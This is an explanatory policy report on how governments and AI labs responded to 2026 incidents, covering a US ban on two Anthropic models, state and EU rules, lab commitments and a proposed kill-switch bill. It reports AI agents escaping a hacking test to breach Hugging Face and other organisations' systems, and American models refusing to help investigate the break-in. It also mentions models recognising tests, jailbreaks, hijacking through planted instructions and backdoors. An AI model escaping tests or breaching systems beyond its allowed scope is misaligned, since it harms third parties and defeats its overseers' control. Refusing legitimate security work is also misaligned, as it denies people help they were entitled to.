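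### The ban on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

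Five Democratic senators described this sequence in a letter to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The department first cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. After private negotiations, the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 for customers the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

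OpenAI came under similar pressure. After talks with the administration, it limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and officials controlled which customers could use the model. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide the model into restricted tiers. Meanwhile, the company was running a much more dangerous test internally. On 27 June its monitoring tool flagged the agents in that test that later attacked Hugging Face.

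The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but objected to secret standards and sudden decisions. They argued that customers who can't rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, they cited a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the ban, though the ban may not have caused the rise. They didn't name the lab, but Z.ai fits their description, since it is listed in Hong Kong and is on a US trade blacklist. They also cited Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because leading American models refused to help. The ban had ended by then, so this example is better evidence about overcautious safeguards than about the ban.

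The episode showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within hours without a new law. But the power covers only access by foreigners, and it shut the model down worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company that checked nationality could have kept serving Americans. The directive also did not forbid Anthropic to train a stronger model, though losing its foreign staff's access would have slowed the research.

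Anthropic had already clashed with the government over limits it had set for itself. In February 2026 it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk as punishment. The limit on autonomous weapons resembles the ban that Türk wanted.

### What did the states and the EU require?

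California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers models before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for any of the three American companies.

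The law's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a hacking test, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under this law.

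New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind the RAISE Act and two similar laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot".

The Trump administration preferred one national policy to a patchwork of state laws. The Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws offering stronger protection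 than the federal rules, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The strictest binding rules on the American labs came from Europe. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, as all the leading American models did, its developer must test it, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

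OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code calls for outside evaluators in many cases and gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

This is closer to what Türk asked for than anything in American federal law. But the AI Act largely exempts research on models that a company has not put on the market, and no frontier lab is yet known to have been fined under these rules. Europe also has no leading lab, except perhaps Mistral, so it can regulate what American companies sell to Europeans more easily than what they build in California.

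### What did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do voluntarily?

On 15 October Anthropic kept Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators by giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

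OpenAI announced its own version a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The delays could matter most, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model is released. Google is not known to have announced anything similar.

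These arrangements give outsiders a better chance of noticing the next suspicious test before it ends in a break-in. Unlike bank examiners, however, METR's staff have no regulator backing them. If they find that a model is unsafe, they can tell Anthropic and eventually the public, but they cannot stop the work. No law prevents either company from ending its arrangement. METR now works inside the two companies that have said most about the danger, so the public depends heavily on one small organization.

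*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked its records after the Hugging Face incident and found three cases in which a Claude model had escaped a test and breached another organization's systems. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limit is stricter than any the law imposed on the company, but it may also make the evaluations less realistic and so easier for a model to recognise as tests.

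More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter about cyberattacks in August. They warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and proposed that frontier labs build better security and monitoring tools, governments pay for much of the defence, and other companies improve their own security. A hospital network that followed this advice would be safer from rogue agents, but the letter did not commit any lab to developing agents more slowly.

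### Did any American lab slow down?

None of the three is known to have slowed training or delayed a release for the sake of pacing after Amodei's essay of 12 September. The clearest earlier examples, both from OpenAI, had other causes. The company delayed GPT-5.6 in June under pressure from officials. After the July break-in, it shelved the research prototype and paused some of its frontier development. OpenAI told Nolan that the prototype was "never intended for public release", and no model planned for release had taken part in the break-in, so shelving the prototype cost the company little commercially.

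The companies kept releasing new models through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after the essay. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points higher than its predecessor on the tester's index.

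This does not prove hypocrisy, because Amodei had said that companies could keep training and releasing models while they agreed on common standards, and they had not yet agreed on any. Readers can also infer little about the speed of research from a release date, since a model released in November was mostly built earlier. Anthropic did limit full access to its new model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying system, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organizations get Mythos.

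Still, if the labs had started to slow down, some sign of it would probably have appeared by December, such as a postponed model or a longer gap between releases. OpenAI is the hardest case to explain. It has promised in its safety policy to halt at the "critical" level until it has adequate controls, and it said in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. It may have judged its controls adequate before continuing. Outsiders could not have checked such a judgement at the time, because the embedded assessors came two months later.

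The companies had been making their promises more conditional. In February 2026, before the summer's alarm, Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge not to train models beyond certain levels without adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. OpenAI's policy also allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. Each change is reasonable by itself, but when every lab makes its caution depend on the others, none has to be cautious first, and a single careless competitor can lower the standard for all of them.

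Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement as companies after their employees published it. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the companies have not broken a promise by continuing AI development.

### What did Chinese law require of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot?

China regulates what its chatbots may tell the public more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company must assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the authorities, before offering it to the Chinese public. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, encourage people to overthrow the state. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

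The technical standard for these assessments requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The 31 risks listed in the standard include political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, but not an agent escaping its developer's control.

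The registration rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have applied if a Chinese company had run a test like the one OpenAI ran in July.

China has no known binding rule aimed specifically at loss of control of frontier models. The government's AI safety framework covers the danger in detail but is only guidance. Some broader rules cover related risks. Research ethics rules from 2023 require an outside expert review of highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specify what labs must do. Network operators must report serious attacks or failures within hours under separate cybersecurity incident rules, a much shorter deadline than California's. These incident rules would probably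 apply if a rogue agent brought down a Chinese network, but regulators wrote them with hackers and technical failures in mind.

China could impose limits quickly because the regulator that already approves public AI services could add a test for dangerous autonomy and refuse to register any model that fails. The United States would need either an act of Congress or another improvised use of export law to create comparable limits.

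The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but the duties on systemic risk still apply if the models are large enough. None of the three Chinese labs was among the first signatories of the code of practice, so they would have to show another way that they comply. Enforcing the rules against a company with few European assets is difficult.

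American politicians have mostly tried to restrict Chinese labs to protect the American lead. In an undated letter, the Office of Senator Cotton calls for strict export controls to "deny Communist China the frontier" and limit China's ability to serve customers around the world. It also warns that Chinese open-weight models may contain hidden backdoors and that audits offer only limited assurance. Export controls can slow a lab down, but they don't require it to test anything, and the lab could spend less on safety to catch up.

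### The Chinese labs' own commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. At the end of 2025, METR knew of 12 companies worldwide that had published such a policy, none of them Chinese.

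DeepSeek and Zhipu also joined a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024. The signatories agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about the risks. The pledge is closer to a statement of good practice than to a red line, because it does not specify a capability at which a company would stop.

In October 2026 Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Few labs have deliberately made a flagship model worse at something customers might pay for. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the model it released was still far better at hacking.

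The weights became public on 4 November, 12 days after the release. Anyone with the right data can now train the missing knowledge back into a copy. A well-funded attacker can overcome either protection, but removing data protects an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because refusals are usually easy to train away.

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to check a model. CAISI, the American testing centre, downloaded DeepSeek's models and published its own evaluation in September 2025. It found that agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but other researchers can check its findings by downloading the same models. Nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated its July test this way. However, downloading a model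 doesn't give outsiders access to the lab's internal tests, accidents or unreleased models, and none of the three Chinese labs is known to have outside evaluators on its premises.

None of them is known to have slowed down either. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro six weeks after Amodei's essay, and DeepSeek was running a new model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei chips by December. They had not endorsed pacing, so they were not breaking a commitment.

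### Did any lab answer Türk's letter?

None of the six is known to have replied publicly. On 19 November, at the RightsX summit in Geneva, Türk said he had written to frontier companies about safeguards. *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026) does not report him mentioning any reply.

A company may have answered privately, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had addressed the UN by late September. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) reports that both used essays, social media posts and speeches to the UN to call for regulation and independent tests before release. They agreed with some of what Türk wanted, but this did not tell him what they would do about human rights due diligence. The newspaper also noted that both companies stood to gain, since they were preparing to sell shares and hoped to influence the rules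 before the midterm elections.

In November, Türk told the summit, "We still have no common rules to pace or steer AI development." He also complained that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. He compared AI with a bottle of milk, which cannot reach a shop without layers of testing and regulation. The comparison works well for products such as chatbots, but less well for frontier research, where the danger can arise before there is a product.

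He also suggested giving AI the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its task during training. In 2023, Anthropic had drawn some of its principles for training Claude from the declaration. A model can learn to give answers that respect human rights and still break into someone else's server while pursuing a test score, so Türk's suggestion would not replace the checks he wanted.

### The call for a global moratorium

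More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium, or temporary ban, on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They want more than Türk, who asked for safeguards, or Amodei, who wanted to slow down without halting training.

A ban avoids some of the problems with pacing. Evaluators would not have to decide whether a lab's safeguards are good enough, and a company could not keep releasing models while it negotiated standards. But somebody would have to define frontier AI, detect secret training and decide when the ban should end. A ban would also prevent the labs from building the more advanced models that Amodei thinks researchers may need to study to make AI safe. People who think alignment research can progress on existing models will find that acceptable.

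No government or lab discussed here is known to have accepted the call. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reported that a group of Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican in July and asked for a narrower treaty to ban the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. States could agree to that without restricting any lab's research.

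### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The response would depend on the severity of the incident, and companies would have to keep forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

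Broadband Breakfast describes the other main terms:

- The bill covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and if a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Companies must report covered incidents within 15 days.
- A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and ten times as much if it ignores an emergency order.
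- The Department of Homeland Security must issue detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

In the bill, to "slow" a system means to limit one that is already running. The department could use this power in an emergency, but not to make a lab train its next model more slowly.

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill probably would not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The break-in began in a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Congress could close this gap by including any incident in which a test affects a computer without its owner's consent.

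The revenue threshold could create another gap by exempting the newest and most capable models if regulators treated each model as a separate system. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, and labs now replace their models every few months. Regulators could avoid this by counting the revenue of a whole product such as ChatGPT.

A kill switch would also do little about open-weight models, since a developer can't turn off copies on other people's computers. It is much more practical for models that stay on a company's own servers. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July by cutting off the models behind them. The bigger problem was that the staff who saw the June alert let the test continue.

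Supporters of the bill include Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, which campaign for stricter rules on AI. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. That support may fall once people learn who would decide on a shutdown and how often shutdowns might interrupt services they use.

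In late June, Moran had introduced a separate bill that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Neither bill had become law by the end of November, and the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it between the elections and the new year. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking member of its leadership. The bill would have a better chance of a vote then, but it would still need to pass the Senate and would probably need Trump's signature.

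### How Türk's demands compare with the limits in force

The table shows the limits as of early December 2026. The EU rules apply only to companies that offer their models in Europe, and the systemic risk duties apply only to the largest models.

| What Türk asked for | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| "Cast iron guarantees" of safety | None; the EU requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks | None; the same EU rules apply, and Chinese guidance covers loss of control |
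| Agreed red lines | None on capabilities; each company sets its own thresholds | Strict Chinese limits on content, but none known on capabilities |
| Human rights due diligence | No general American duty; the EU risk rules cover some threats to rights | No general Chinese duty known; the same EU rules apply |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required by California and the EU, with narrow definitions in California; a federal system is in preparation | Required for cybersecurity incidents in China, and by the EU |
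| Independent checks with access to models, documents and tests | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI; no embedded evaluators known at Google | No embedded evaluators known; anyone can test the open-weight models |
| Continuous monitoring of human rights | None by an independent body | None by an independent body |
| A common American and Chinese approach | Talks and a channel for incidents, but no shared rules for labs | The same |
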